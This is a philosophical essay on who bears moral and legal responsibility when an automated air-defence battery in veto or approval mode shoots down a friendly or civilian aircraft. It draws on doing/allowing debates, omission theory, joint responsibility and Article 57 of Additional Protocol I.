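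Some philosophers think it does not matter whether we call it killing or letting die. James Rachels compared two men who each want a young cousin dead. Smith drowns his cousin in the bath. Jones comes in to do the same, finds the boy already unconscious under the water, and watches him drown. Rachels saw no moral difference between them and inferred that killing is in itself no worse than letting die. If he is right, A and B are morally the same, because the officer has the same evidence and belief in both, and the same people die.

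Bennett reached a similar conclusion and tried to explain why most people disagree. Killing seems worse, he suggested, because avoiding it is usually easy, whereas saving a life often takes effort or sacrifice. If that is the only reason to be more lenient about letting die, it does not apply to the officer in B, because pressing a button to save the airliner would have been about as easy for her as not pressing one would have been for the officer in A.

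Defenders of the distinction deny that Rachels's pair of cases proves so much. Shelly Kagan, who is himself a critic of the distinction, objected that a factor might make no difference in one pair of cases and still matter in others, because moral factors need not simply add up. Frances Kamm denies that the two men are equal even in Rachels's cases. She thinks that if someone could bring the boy back to life by killing the man responsible, it would be permissible to kill Smith but not Jones.

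Quinn defended the distinction by appealing to rights. He argued that your body would not really belong to you if anyone could kill you whenever others stood to gain more than you would lose, so your right not to be killed must be stronger than other people's right to your help. Howard-Snyder replied that this shows only that some rights must take priority, not why these ones should. But if Quinn's argument works, it applies to the passengers in the airliner whichever mode the battery is in, because their bodies belong to them in either case.

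This creates a difficulty for anyone who holds both that the distinction between doing and allowing harm matters and that a silent supervisor only allows harm. The track may be an airliner or may be about to attack the base, so the officer has to weigh two risks. In approval mode, she does harm if she wrongly approves the launch, but only allows harm if she wrongly withholds approval. Under the doctrine, she therefore needs strong evidence before she approves.

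In veto mode, the officer risks only allowing harm to the passengers if she stays silent, but if she halts the missile she removes a protection that the base already has. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Jeff McMahan holds that someone who removes protection merely allows harm only if she provided it herself, and only if it still needs something from her or has not yet begun to work. The officer in E did not provide the protection, so if the track had been a real attacker and she had halted the missile, she would by this rule have *done* harm to the people at the base. McMahan softens the rule for people who act as a team, and a battery's crew might qualify. Without that exception, she would need better evidence to stop the weapon than to let it fire.

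The army would then have weakened the passengers' claim not to be shot down when it turned a switch, although nothing about them or the evidence had changed. That is hard to accept, so there is reason to doubt either that a silent supervisor merely lets people die or that the distinction between killing and letting die matters much in her case.

### When people answer for what they did not do

An officer who merely allowed the deaths could still be to blame for them. People regularly blame those who let their houseplants die or leave a child uneducated. But there are so many omissions that people need a way to pick out the ones that matter for blame. Fischer (1997), in *Responsibility, Control, and Omissions*, uses "omission" for anything a person does not do, and notes that in this sense we are all omitting to stop the Earth's rotation.

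It is usually fair to hold someone responsible for an omission if she could have acted, knew or should have known that action was called for, and had a duty to act. The duty separates the supervisor from everyone else near the battery. A cook who saw the screen also failed to halt the launch, but halting launches was not the cook's job. An assigned duty also makes it much less important whether the supervisor did harm or allowed it. On most accounts, parents who do not feed their child let the child die rather than kill the child, but nobody thinks this excuses them.

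In B and E the officer had the duty, the button worked and the evidence was on her screen, so she is responsible for not halting the launch. Whether she deserves blame depends on whether the evidence should have made her doubt the classification. The same test applies to the officer who approved the launch in A. How to divide the blame between her and whoever put her there is a separate question.

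### The disconnected button

In D the officer could not have stopped the launch, though she thought she could. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, whose theory of free will underlies the tracking and tracing conditions for meaningful human control, describe a very similar case. A man called John, out for a walk by the sea, notices that a child is in danger of drowning. He thinks he could swim out and rescue the child but decides not to bother, and the child drowns. Unknown to John, sharks were swimming near the shore and would have eaten him on the way. Fischer and Ravizza hold that John is not responsible for failing to save the child, though he may be responsible for deciding not to help and for not trying.

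Clarke (2011), in *Omissions, Responsibility, and Symmetry*, rejects much of their general theory but agrees with them about the sharks. Fischer also discusses a case by Alison McIntyre that is even closer to the officer's, because it involves a duty and broken equipment. A forest ranger has a duty to light a backfire to stop an approaching forest fire, but does nothing out of laziness. The ranger does not know that the fuel tank has leaked dry and the matches are wet. McIntyre and Fischer agree that the ranger is not responsible for failing to stop the fire.

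McIntyre's second version of the story suggests that people can be responsible for failing to do something they could not have done. Here the fuel and matches are fine, but fanatical opponents of fire prevention have hired a neurologist to monitor the ranger's thoughts and change the ranger's decision at the first sign of seriously considering a backfire. The ranger never considers it, so the neurologist never intervenes. The ranger could not have stopped this fire either, yet does seem responsible for letting it burn.

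McIntyre and Clarke explain the difference by pointing out that an attempt by the ranger would have failed with wet matches but worked with dry ones. Fischer gives a fuller explanation in terms of two stages of control. First, the person's behaviour must come from a process of her own that can respond to reasons. Second, what happens in the world must depend on how she moves. To test the second stage, he keeps the actual circumstances fixed, including the wet matches, and ignores interventions that never took place, such as the neurologist's.

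For the officer in D the connection fails at the second stage, because no movement of her finger would have saved the airliner. She is therefore not responsible for the deaths, but if she should have pressed the button given the evidence, she is responsible for not trying. Quinn's account does not make her responsible for the deaths either, because it covers only objects over which a person has some control, and the loose wire left her with no control over this missile. The conclusion about D is therefore about as firm as the conclusion about A.

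The same reasoning applies to a veto window too short for anyone to use. A supervisor who has two seconds to read the screen, doubt the computer and reach a working button is in much the same position as one whose button has come loose. An army that wants supervisors to be responsible for wrong launches has to make sure that an attempt to stop one would usually succeed.

### Attending to another track

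The officer in C made no decision about the airliner, because she did not know that the battery had selected it. Fischer and Ravizza allow that responsibility may require awareness, but Clarke notes that their wording also includes people who "could reasonably have been expected to be aware". This allows for responsibility through negligence, which means failing to take the care that one can reasonably expect of someone in that position.

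An earlier example of Clarke's, which Fischer also discusses, shows how someone can be responsible for an omission that never entered his mind. Sam promises to look after a child called Freddy and then forgets. Clarke holds Sam responsible for not turning up, because his absence depended on his forgetting, and he is responsible for forgetting.

The officer may have a much better excuse than Sam. If the other track was a missile a minute from the base, she was doing her job, and she could not study two tracks at once. If she had already found that track harmless, or if an alarm had told her that a launch was coming, she was negligent, because a reasonable supervisor would have looked. Her inattention may also result from an earlier choice. If she left the battery in veto mode knowing that more tracks were coming than she could follow, she may be to blame for that decision even if she did her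 best afterwards. If somebody else decided how many tracks she had to watch, we need to ask whether that person took enough care.

Quinn's test does not give one answer for C either. If she would have been content for the launch to fail, she resembles the person who leaves the train running and goes to treat the wounded, and she allows the deaths. But if she looked away because she was relying on the battery to shoot at whatever it selected, she wanted it to keep working without her, and she is closer to the passenger who needs the train to go on. The arguments show which facts matter in C, but we cannot settle the case without knowing those facts.

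### The capacity not to shoot

Another objection to veto mode is that soldiers lose some of their agency when a weapon can fire without their approval. In *Morally Repugnant Weaponry?*, Leveringhaus (2022) argues that human agency in war consists partly in being able to refuse. Soldiers have often not engaged the enemy, even when ordered to. A weapon with no supervisor will attack once it has picked a target, and nobody can revise the decision to kill.

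Leveringhaus grants that enemy combatants have no right not to be attacked, so he does not rest his argument on their rights. He thinks it is often better for soldiers to spare people they are permitted to kill, and that pity, empathy or mercy can move them to do so. Critics might object that modern weapons already put soldiers so far from their targets that little of that feeling remains. He answers that even a bomber pilot at high altitude must decide to push the button, and that the operator of a weapon in veto mode can still override it, though he concedes that the operator's real ability to do so might be "vanishingly small".

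On Leveringhaus's account, then, veto mode preserves the capacity not to shoot. But it changes what the soldier must do to use that capacity. A soldier who feels pity or doubt only has to refrain in approval mode, but in veto mode must press a button before the window closes. If the officer still can't decide between the two readings of the track when time runs out, the airliner is spared in approval mode, but the missile launches in veto mode. The soldiers who held their fire against orders spared people simply by not shooting, whereas a supervisor in veto mode has to intervene to spare anyone. Experiments would be needed to show whether people find it harder to act on a doubt than to refrain because of one.

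How much this matters depends on the target. Mercy does not apply to missiles, so veto mode takes away very little of what Leveringhaus wants to protect when the target is a missile salvo. It takes away more when the targets are aircraft with crews. The airliner's passengers were civilians with a right not to be attacked, so protecting them required the officer's doubt rather than her mercy, and in approval mode that doubt would have been enough to prevent the launch. Leveringhaus also accepts that saving enough lives could justify giving up some human agency, though he puts the burden of proof on those who want to give it up. That burden is easiest to meet in a saturation attack.

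### Switching the mode on

One reply to this objection is that nobody gave up their agency, because switching on veto mode is itself an act, and whoever does it could have refused. This reply can draw on Leveringhaus, who was answering a different argument, that weapons without supervisors violate human dignity because a machine decides who dies. He imagines a programmer called Tam who sets a weapon to find and attack enemy combatants. Leveringhaus says that Tam, not the machine, has decided to take life. The machine only selects one combatant rather than another, and he sees no great moral difference between that and an artilleryman's shell, which also kills whoever happens to be there.

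The reply works best when the weapon hits the kind of target that someone chose, and the airliner was not that kind of target. When the officer in B switched the mode on, she authorised attacks on hostile aircraft, and nobody ever decided to shoot down an airliner. She could not have had doubts about this particular track then, because it did not appear until later in her shift. By switching the mode on, she created a risk that the battery would misidentify something. Leveringhaus, like Miller, holds people responsible for deploying a weapon they know to be unpredictable, and he adds that the risk may be reasonable or reckless depending on the circumstances. Because she had a choice at the start of the shift, she can fairly be asked why she took the risk, but that choice does not replace the lost chance to spare the airliner by hesitating.

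Still, the officer in B switched the system on, and that changes the verdict. On Foot's account, switching it on started the sequence that killed the passengers, unless the computer's classification counts as the start of a new sequence. The officer could later have stopped what she had begun, but did not. Philosophers have studied this situation using the example of a poisoner who poisons a teapot in the morning and can still warn the victim in the afternoon. If the poisoner says nothing, she does not kill a second time, but she lets her earlier act become a killing.

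Jason Hanna thinks that this lies between doing harm and allowing it. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains his argument, the poisoner must warn her one victim even if she could save five strangers from drowning instead, so her silence is worse than an ordinary failure to rescue. But she may not drive over an unconscious person to deliver the warning, even if five people are about to drink the poison. She would be allowed to if keeping silent were as bad as killing the five now. Ingmar Persson is suspicious of giving one's own past acts this weight, which he thinks has an air of "moral self-indulgence". The officer in B is also less guilty than the poisoner, since switching on the mode may have been reasonable at the time. But if Hanna is right, the officer in B had a reason to halt the missile that the officer in E lacked, because her own act had put the airliner in danger.

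Two independent arguments therefore lead to the conclusion that the officer in B killed the passengers. Quinn's argument rests on the officer's wanting the missile to hit, and the argument from Foot's account rests on the officer's having switched on the mode. Anyone who denies the conclusion has to reject both arguments.

There is no such agreement about E. Quinn would say that she killed the passengers, while on Foot's account she normally only failed to save them. Taking over the console may be enough to make it killing. If orders require a supervisor at the screen for veto mode to stay on, then by sitting down she keeps the battery ready to fire when it would otherwise have returned to waiting for approval. That looks like Foot's other way of doing harm, keeping a sequence going when it would have stopped, although she is keeping the mode going and not yet any particular attack. If her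 colleague told her about the setting and she had the authority to change it, leaving it on was also her decision. If nobody told her, she may not have known that her silence would let the battery fire, and the fair question is whether she should have checked, as it was for the tactical director in 2003.

The arguments do not settle whether the officer in E killed anyone. They come much closer to showing that she has to answer for the launch, because if she knew the mode was on, she had the same duty and evidence as the officer in B, and a button that worked.

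## Who answers: the supervisor or the commander

The supervisor who took over the console from a colleague did not choose veto mode, and the commanders who chose it may have been asleep when the battery fired. Under one proposal, she and the commanders are jointly responsible, because she could have halted the weapon and they set it to fire unless someone stopped it. Others look for a responsible person before anyone switches the weapon on, when there is still time to think.

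### Responsible together

Miller bases his defense of joint responsibility on a theory of joint action. People act jointly when each intentionally does their part, correctly believing that the parts together will achieve a shared end, and when each has that end only because the others have it too. In his example, a soldier reports that a man seems to be burying a bomb. Analysts study close-up drone images and confirm the report, their commander gives the order, and an operator fires. Each is individually responsible for their own part and jointly responsible with the others for the man's death. An operator acting on orders may be less responsible than the commander, but the order does not necessarily remove the operator's responsibility.

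In veto mode, nobody gives an order to fire at a particular target. Miller separates what commanders decide before a mission from what happens during it. Beforehand, they choose a kind of target, such as all enemy combatants in a certain area, and decide to use a weapon in veto mode. During the mission, the computer picks out individual targets that fit, and the weapon fires after a delay that gives people time to override it. The commanders are jointly responsible for both choices. Since Miller's definition of joint action covers omissions, a supervisor who deliberately lets a launch go ahead can also be doing her part in the joint action, whether or not her omission counts as killing.

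Miller describes the power to override as a kind of "meta control". The supervisor can shut the weapon down or take it over by hand, though it then does its military job much worse. He adds that shutting it down leaves the force no worse off than if nobody had switched on automatic control. In practice, this may often be untrue. A navy that counts on automatic defences may give a ship a smaller crew or send it closer to the enemy, and the supervisor can't undo those decisions in the middle of an attack. The more a force depends on veto mode, the worse off a halt leaves it, and so the supervisor is less free to order one.

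How much responsibility the override gives her depends on what she can do with it. Miller distinguishes three situations:

| Situation | What the supervisor can do | Who is responsible, according to Miller |
|---|---|---|
| There is time and information to judge every target | Halt any engagement on the basis of an informed judgement | He gives no separate verdict, but his general account makes the supervisor and commanders jointly responsible |
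| There are too many attackers to judge singly | Stop the whole defence, before it starts or at any point during it | The supervisor, if she fails to stop it when she should or stops it when she should not; the commanders, for using veto mode and for its results |
| There is one attacker and no time for an informed judgement | Press the button without good grounds | The commanders who chose to use the weapon |

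A supervisor who can judge every target must answer for letting a missile hit a friendly aircraft she could have recognised. The commanders must answer for it too, and they may also have to explain why they used veto mode when approval mode might have been adequate.

Earlier in the same year, Miller considered the case of many attackers in *Collective Moral Responsibility, Institutionalisation and Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems (LAWS)* (2025), a policy note for an international commission on military AI set up by the Dutch government. He imagined a squadron of crewed aircraft attacking a warship, with no civilians nearby. The supervisor is responsible if she fails to stop the automatic defence when her orders require her to, and also if she stops it when they forbid it. Miller wrote in the note that using veto mode in such a case "seems morally justified", but in the later article he wrote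 only that it "could be", depending on the likely outcomes and what is at stake.

Miller also wants commanders to plan for such attacks in advance. A commander who switches on veto mode in an emergency is responsible for what it does. If the navy makes that decision part of a commander's job, the commander also has a duty to work out beforehand when to use the mode. Miller thinks this duty, like the supervisor's, is moral as well as official.

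Miller's example of a single attacker is a suicide bomber about to deliver a massively destructive bomb to a city. Shooting the attacker down is likely to kill some civilians nearby, and Miller supposes that the computer has probably picked the wrong target. Only the scale of the possible attack could then justify firing. Suppose there is a one-in-ten chance that the bomb is real, that it would kill 10,000 people, and that firing would kill 50 people either way. Holding fire would lead to 1,000 deaths on average, and firing would lead to 50 plus a tenth of whatever deaths the interception failed to prevent. Miller does not make this kind of calculation. He calls the case a dilemma, says the right answer may vary from one setting to another, and leaves open whether there is always a right answer.

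He holds the commanders responsible and does not mention the supervisor. It seems right to leave her out, since she could only press the button blindly. But this means that her power to override makes her responsible only when she can base its use on a judgement. Commanders who use veto mode when she cannot do so also cannot defend themselves by saying that a human was there to stop the weapon.

### Thirty tracks in ninety seconds

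The attack on the warship doesn't show what happens to targets that nobody had time to look at. Suppose that 30 tracks approach a battery and the supervisor has 90 seconds before it is too late to affect any of them. Two of the tracks are friendly aircraft and 28 are attackers, but the computer has classified all 30 as hostile. The supervisor takes the tracks in random order and always judges them correctly, but each one takes her nine seconds, so she judges ten and never gets to the other 20.

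On average, the 20 tracks she misses include 1.3 friendly aircraft (20/30 × 2) and 18.7 attackers (20/30 × 28). In veto mode the battery fires at all 20, and in approval mode it fires at none of them. The average results for the whole attack are:

| | Veto mode | Approval mode |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers fired at | 28 | 9.3 |
| Attackers left alone | 0 | 18.7 |
| Friendly aircraft fired at | 1.3 | 0 |
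| Friendly aircraft left alone | 0.7 | 2 |

The supervisor does the same work in both modes and makes no mistakes. The columns differ only because of the tracks she never judged, and the setting determined what happened to those.

In veto mode, the supervisor finds both friendly aircraft in only about one attack in ten (10/30 × 9/29). In the rest, the battery fires at one or both of them, even though she is faultless. A commander who knows roughly how many tracks to expect and how long each one takes to judge could work this out in advance. If the battery then shoots down a friendly aircraft, the commander may still be able to justify choosing veto mode, since approval mode would have let 14 attackers through for each friendly aircraft it saved. But the commander cannot call the shootdown unforeseeable, or say that preventing it was the supervisor's job.

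The supervisor's one power over the 20 tracks was to stop the whole defence, which would have spared any friendly aircraft the battery had not yet fired at and let the remaining attackers through. On Miller's account, she is responsible for deciding whether to stop it. But the commander had already made much the same decision with more time to think, and she would need a reason to reverse it. The tracks she does judge might give her one. If the commander expected two friendly aircraft in 30, and three of her first five tracks turn out to be friendly, the commander's estimate is probably badly wrong and she should consider stopping the defence. It is reasonable to expect a supervisor to notice this, but not to judge 30 tracks in the time it takes to judge ten.

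Three supervisors dividing the tracks could have judged all 30, and so could one supervisor with a display that let her judge a track in three seconds. Either change would have removed the difference between the two modes. Whoever decided that one supervisor was enough and whoever designed the screen therefore share responsibility for the 20 unjudged tracks. The designer could also have put the most doubtful tracks at the top of the list, so that the supervisor did not have to take them at random.

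Miller's joint responsibility can include all of these people, but it is less helpful for deciding how responsible each of them is. Miller suggests that the law might punish a whole unit for a very bad outcome, including members who only failed to stop the others, and that commanders should generally face heavier punishment than their subordinates. But he does not say how to compare the responsibility of the commander who chose the mode with that of the official who cut the crew, or whether the supervisor bears any responsibility for a particular aircraft she never had time to look at.

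### Blame for the person nearest the button

An inquiry into the loss of a friendly aircraft may start with the supervisor rather than the staffing plan. She was at the console, her job was to halt wrong launches, and she did not halt this one. Madeleine Elish, who studies how people work with automated systems, calls someone in this position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. A human operator can likewise absorb the blame for an accident and protect the reputation of the machine and its makers, even though the design gave the operator very little control.

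Devitt (2023), in *Meaningful Human Command*, applies Elish's idea of the moral crumple zone to soldiers. Neta Crawford, writing about civilian deaths in war, distinguishes "bad apples", who know what they ought to do and deliberately do otherwise, from "mad apples", who have lost their grasp of what they ought to do. Devitt adds a third type, "cooked apples", who are sane and well-meaning but have become moral crumple zones because their role in the system leaves them without independence, an adequate picture of the situation, or the ability to act on their intentions. She thinks these soldiers are not responsible for their decisions.

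The supervisor only partly meets Devitt's conditions. She had full control over the ten tracks she judged, and if she had let the weapon shoot down a friendly aircraft among them, it would be fair to blame her. She had no picture of the situation for the other 20. Blaming her for those would make her a crumple zone, absorbing blame for the people who decided how many supervisors there would be. The tactical director in the F-18 shootdown may have been in a similar position.

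Miller can accept much of this. He holds that armed forces have a moral obligation to design the weapon and the supervisor's post so that she can exercise her moral judgement responsibly. An army that gives her more tracks than she can judge has failed to meet that obligation before the attack begins. But investigators, journalists or a grieving family may not draw his distinction between being responsible and being blameworthy. If the army announces that supervisors are responsible for what their weapons do, many people will take this to mean the supervisors are to blame.

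Unfair blame could also make the weapons more dangerous. Devitt expects that people who cannot keep up with a fast system will come to feel powerless, and may avoid intervening even when things seem to be going badly, to avoid blame for their actions. A supervisor who halts the defence and lets a missile through has visibly acted, whereas one who does nothing while the battery hits a friendly aircraft can at least say that the computer chose the target. An army that wants supervisors to use the veto would have to protect those who halt a launch for good reasons but turn out to be wrong.

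### Deciding in advance

Proposals that assign responsibility to someone who had time to think before the engagement are meant to avoid this problem, but the facts can change after that person decides. Suppose a commander checks that no allied flights are due to pass through a certain sector, then switches a battery to veto mode at dusk, to fire until dawn at any aircraft that enters it. At midnight, an allied transport plane with a damaged engine and a dead transponder turns into the sector to reach the nearest runway. Its pilot has told an air traffic controller, but the battery's sensors detect only an aircraft that does not identify itself.

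Devitt's own proposal is modeled on the advance care directives that patients have used since the 1970s to refuse treatments such as tube feeding or resuscitation if they become unable to decide for themselves. She suggests that commanders could write an *advance control directive* for a weapon that will act too fast for anyone to supervise, or so slowly that supervisors would stop paying attention. As in a contract, the commander would decide in advance what the weapon may do and accept responsibility for the consequences.

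The commander would prepare the directive over many sessions with lawyers, engineers, operational experts and specialists in simulation and decision-making. They would slow down simulations of fast engagements until a person could follow each decision, and speed up those of long patrols. The directive would describe the weapon and its weaknesses, the conditions in which it may operate, the missions and settings the commander authorises, the commander's goals and attitude to risk, and who is responsible for which functions. It would also require the weapon to keep records for later review. The commander who signs it would need to know the weapon in detail, and Devitt suggests that more senior commanders should understand the main points and accept ultimate responsibility for its use.

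The directive would count only if the commander had made a free and informed decision. A doctor can invalidate a patient's directive by withholding important information, and Devitt thinks the same applies when a commander's staff present only the facts that suit their own plans. This would help when programmers know a weapon's limits but commanders overestimate it. A commander could not plead ignorance if the programmers had explained the limits, but some of the responsibility would return to the programmers if they had hidden them.

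Devitt acknowledges that the medical evidence is discouraging, with research finding that advance care directives often make little difference to the outcomes that matter. Decisions near the end of life change quickly with the patient's condition, and patients and doctors find it very hard to discuss every possible situation. She warns anyone who plans to use autonomous weapons in confusing and unpredictable conflicts to take this seriously. She replies that weapons, unlike people, can have a limited set of functions, and that a weapon will not change its mind or depart from what the commander authorised.

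That reply does not solve the problem of the transport plane. Medical directives often fail because the patient's situation no longer matches the one described, and stricter obedience would not fix that. The commander's team could have told the battery to hold fire on anything slow and descending, or to return to approval mode, but only if they had thought of a damaged aircraft heading for the runway. Otherwise, the battery would follow its instructions perfectly and shoot the plane down. Devitt wants the weapon to compare what it detects with the situations in the directive, but it could fail to distinguish this plane from a hostile one.

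Someone would have to hear from the air traffic controller and stop the battery. Devitt's list of what goes in a directive includes the duties of any soldiers near the weapon to watch what it does and intervene if necessary, so a directive could assign a named person to listen for new information all night. But that person would be a supervisor, and the army would need to give her enough time and a reliable link to the controller. If the directive gave nobody this job, and the team could not reasonably have foreseen the emergency, we could not tell from Devitt's proposal who should have saved the plane.

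The comparison with medicine has another weakness. A patient's directive has authority because it concerns her own body, but a commander's directive concerns other people's lives, and the transport's crew never agreed to it. Devitt considers the objection that commanders do not risk their own lives, and answers that they still risk legal consequences and lasting moral distress. Those risks give commanders a reason to take care, but not a patient's authority. A signed directive can show who decided to risk the crew's lives, but not whether the risk was justified.

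### Weapons that extend a person's will

Wood (2026) argues that people can control a weapon even when nobody can call it back. He distinguishes *will-extending* systems, which carry out what someone has decided, from *will-offloading* systems, which lead their users to defer to the machine and stop deciding. His main example of a will-offloading system is software that recommends targets. Wood thinks a soldier who approves whatever the software recommends controls nothing, even though no strike can happen without her consent.

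To explain how a weapon can extend someone's will without supervision, Wood borrows Sean Welsh's distinction between the "policy loop", in which people set the rules the weapon follows, and the "firing loop", in which the weapon applies them. He thinks meaningful human control depends on the policy loop. Suppose a weapon can tell tanks from cars by radar, sound and vibrations in the ground, but cannot tell a tank from a bulldozer. A soldier who wants to destroy every armoured vehicle in one square of the map could keep the weapon away from farms and building sites, or send it out at night when few people are using heavy machinery. They could also require several sensors to agree before the weapon attacks, or load a list of markings that identify vehicles it must not attack.

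If the weapon destroys a bulldozer anyway, Wood holds that the soldier was still in control and is responsible for the result. He compares this with a soldier who throws a grenade into a building from which enemies are firing, knowing that there may be civilians inside. The thrower controls the grenade but not everything that happens when it explodes. To have this kind of control, the soldier must understand the weapon well enough to reasonably foresee what it will do. Wood's argument does not cover weapons that keep learning after release.

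Wood replies that facts can change after any weapon is released. Even a bullet takes time to reach its target, and someone may step in front of it. He says that people never fully control outcomes, only the actions and processes they start, and that they need to take more precautions as the time between release and impact grows. This is true, but the amount of time matters a great deal. If there is a 1 per cent chance in any hour that an unexpected allied aircraft will enter the commander's sector, the chance of one entering while the battery is in veto mode is about one in 600 over ten minutes and about one in nine over a 12-hour night. The commander gives the same instruction in both cases, but takes a much greater risk with other people's lives by leaving it in force all night.

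On Wood's account, the commander is responsible if the battery shoots down the transport, because the commander set the rules, understood the battery and could have foreseen that an aircraft in trouble might need the runway. Wood would say that the commander had control and may have used it badly, just as someone who fires a gun blindly into the air controls the gun but uses it recklessly. This usefully corrects the idea that nobody is responsible for an attack that no human approved, but it covers only the decision at dusk. By midnight the controller knows about the plane, and the soldiers at the battery may be able to stop the launch. Wood is defending weapons that nobody can stop once they are in use, so he has no reason to give these people a duty to act.

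Under Wood's distinction, a battery in veto mode can extend the will of the commander who set its rules. But the supervisor, like the soldier who uses software that recommends targets, sees a target only after the computer has chosen it. Wood thinks this order is harmful because the machine's suggestion influences all the thinking that follows. So the battery may extend the commander's will while the supervisor offloads hers onto it. If so, the commander bears more responsibility than the supervisor, although the supervisor was the last person who could have stopped the launch.

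### Resolving not to call it back

MacIntosh (2021), in *Fire and Forget*, goes further and argues that people sometimes ought not to call a weapon back even when they can. He imagines someone who chooses the action with the highest expected moral value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's moral value multiplied by its probability. MacIntosh thinks that if she has calculated this carefully before activating the weapon, being disposed to reconsider could make things worse.

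He gives several reasons. She may expect to think less clearly in the confusion of battle, and so trust her earlier judgement. She may expect that pity will tempt her to call off an attack that would save more lives in the long run. She may have made a threat that works only if the enemy believes she will carry it out whatever happens. The weapon may be safer without a recall signal, because an enemy who learned to imitate the signal could take it over. In all these cases, he holds that she should think for as long as the situation allows, activate the weapon and then leave it alone.

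The argument about threats is the most controversial. If a threat was meant to prevent an attack and the attack has happened anyway, carrying out the threat may achieve nothing. MacIntosh answers that someone who adopts a strategy comes to care about carrying it out, and so no longer sees doing so as acting against her wishes. That may explain why she would keep to the strategy, but it gives the people she is about to kill no reason to accept the strategy. The commander of a battery defending a base at night does not need this argument, because he would want to leave the battery alone mainly to avoid the danger of confused second thoughts.

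MacIntosh accepts that new facts can change what the commander ought to do. If she knew from the start that she would feel compassion, feeling it later is no reason to stop. If she discovers that the weapon will kill many more people than she predicted, she should reconsider and perhaps abort. The transport plane's presence is clearly a new fact, since she had assumed that no allied aircraft would enter the sector. So MacIntosh's view implies that someone who learns about the plane in time should halt the battery. If the missile had already launched and nobody could abort it, his view might even require someone to warn the pilot.

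A commander who switches on the battery and refuses all messages until dawn will not be tempted by pity, but also won't learn of an allied plane in trouble. A commander who accepts messages will receive some false reports, perhaps including an enemy's claim that an attacking aircraft is an allied plane in trouble. The supervisor must then decide at midnight whether a report is a reason to stop the weapon or the sort of confusion the commander resolved at dusk to ignore. That decision is difficult even with the commander's resolution to guide her. It could help if the commander also said which kinds of report should override the resolution.

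MacIntosh would sometimes prefer to give this work to a machine that could detect changes in the situation and abort the attack itself. He thinks getting the decision right matters more than who or what makes it. He also rejects a human veto when the weapon would have to slow down to allow for one, because the delay would lead to morally worse results. That objection applies to the delay in Miller's account, but it has much less force against a weapon like Patriot, whose crew can reconsider while the missile is in flight.

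But MacIntosh's proposal does not settle who answers if the machine fails to recognise the transport plane. He says commanders are still to blame if they deliberately hand decisions to someone they know is likely to abuse them, or to a highly unpredictable machine. He also says a commander may be justified in taking a small risk of disaster for a large enough moral gain. If the commander took a justified risk and the machine fired on the plane, there may be no one to blame.

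He does not always regard this as a defect. In a firing squad, nobody knows whose bullet killed the prisoner, and he thinks it can be right to spare the consciences of drone operators in the same way. He would also use a machine to replace people who must follow rules so strictly that they have no real power over a decision to kill, because they will still feel guilty about the deaths. Elish's warning about crumple zones concerns people in much the same position, but removing the supervisor would address it only if responsibility then moved to the people who designed and deployed the weapon. If responsibility disappeared instead, the supervisor would be better off, but the dead pilot's family would have nobody to hold to account.

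### Accepting the blame beforehand

Someone could also close the gap by volunteering to take responsibility. On this view, a person who designs or deploys an unpredictable weapon makes a moral gamble. She hopes it will never do anything terrible, and agrees in advance to be responsible if it does. She must accept this responsibility personally, as a judgement on her own character, and not merely as the holder of a rank or office.

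People normally blame someone for an outcome if she intended it, caused it, understood what might follow, and could have chosen otherwise. An unpredictable weapon can make the first three conditions hard to meet, even when she could have chosen otherwise. Under the proposal, her agreement is supposed to make it fair to blame her anyway. This partly answers Sparrow's objection about the commanding officer, because she at least knew about the risk and chose to take it.

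Supporters of this view allow the gamble only with weapons that are not meant to kill people. They count a weapon meant to destroy equipment as non-lethal, even if it may kill someone by accident. They would therefore accept a battery set to fire only at ballistic missiles, although a battery in that setting killed Lieutenant White in 2003. They would reject the commander's plan for the night because it set the battery to fire at crewed aircraft. If the battery had been set to fire only at missiles and had mistaken the transport for one, a commander who had accepted the gamble would be responsible, however unlikely the mistake was.

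This makes it clear who must answer for a mistake, but it gives nobody a duty to prevent one. The commander can accept the blame for shooting down the transport and still have nobody listening to the air traffic controller. An army could also ask the supervisor to accept responsibility, but her acceptance would have to be real. If she knows how many tracks she can judge, thinks the number is reasonable and can refuse the post without harming her career, she may fairly take on the risk. A junior soldier who signs a form because someone has ordered her to the console has accepted very little, and her signature would only make it easier for others to blame her.

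## What the rules require: approval or the power to stop

The law of war imposes a duty to stop a wrong attack. A commander who accepts the blame in advance has not promised to do that. Article 57(2)(b) of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires an attack to be "cancelled or suspended" when it becomes apparent that the target is not military or has special protection, or when the attack can be expected to cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military advantage anticipated. The United States never ratified the protocol, but the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, holds that customary law imposes much the same duty on every state.

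Under the article, an attack must stop if it becomes apparent that it is unlawful and someone can still stop it. The article does not require anyone to approve each target, or require armies to fit every weapon with a halt button, since they may lawfully fire shells they cannot call back. It does not directly settle whether a supervisor's silence may count as permission to fire.

### Seconds to act in

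A supervisor can have enough time to act on a clear warning but far too little to discover a mistake herself. Suppose a veto window lasts 12 seconds, she needs nine to judge a track, and a halt takes two to work. If she looks at the track at once, she finishes with a second to spare. If she spends the first four seconds on another track, she cannot reach a judgement in time. Nothing becomes apparent to her, so the duty to cancel never arises. But if an air traffic controller tells her after eight seconds that the track is an airliner, she has to cancel the attack, because she has four seconds left and needs only two.

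Under this paragraph alone, an army would benefit from telling its supervisors as little as possible. But another part of Article 57 requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that its targets are military. In veto mode, the person who decides is most plausibly the commander who switches the mode on. The commander cannot verify a track that has not appeared yet, but can check flight plans, narrow the computer's criteria and arrange a link to the controllers.

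The duty to verify may also limit the choice of mode. Several protocols to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the treaty under which states negotiate about autonomous weapons, define feasible precautions as those that are practicable in the circumstances, including military considerations. When traffic is light enough for someone to check every track, a commander who leaves the battery in veto mode with nobody checking has not done everything feasible. The same definition gives a commander much more latitude during a missile salvo. States have not agreed on this reading, but it follows the text closely and matches the moral case for preferring approval mode where it is adequate.

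Article 57 protects civilians, so it would cover the airliner in the earlier example but probably not the Tornado or the F-18. Allied aircrew depend mainly on their own side's procedures and rules of engagement for protection.

### Directive 3000.09

The United States set out its policy in Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). One of its aims is to reduce unintended engagements, which include any use of force, such as friendly fire, against people or objects that commanders and operators did not mean to target.

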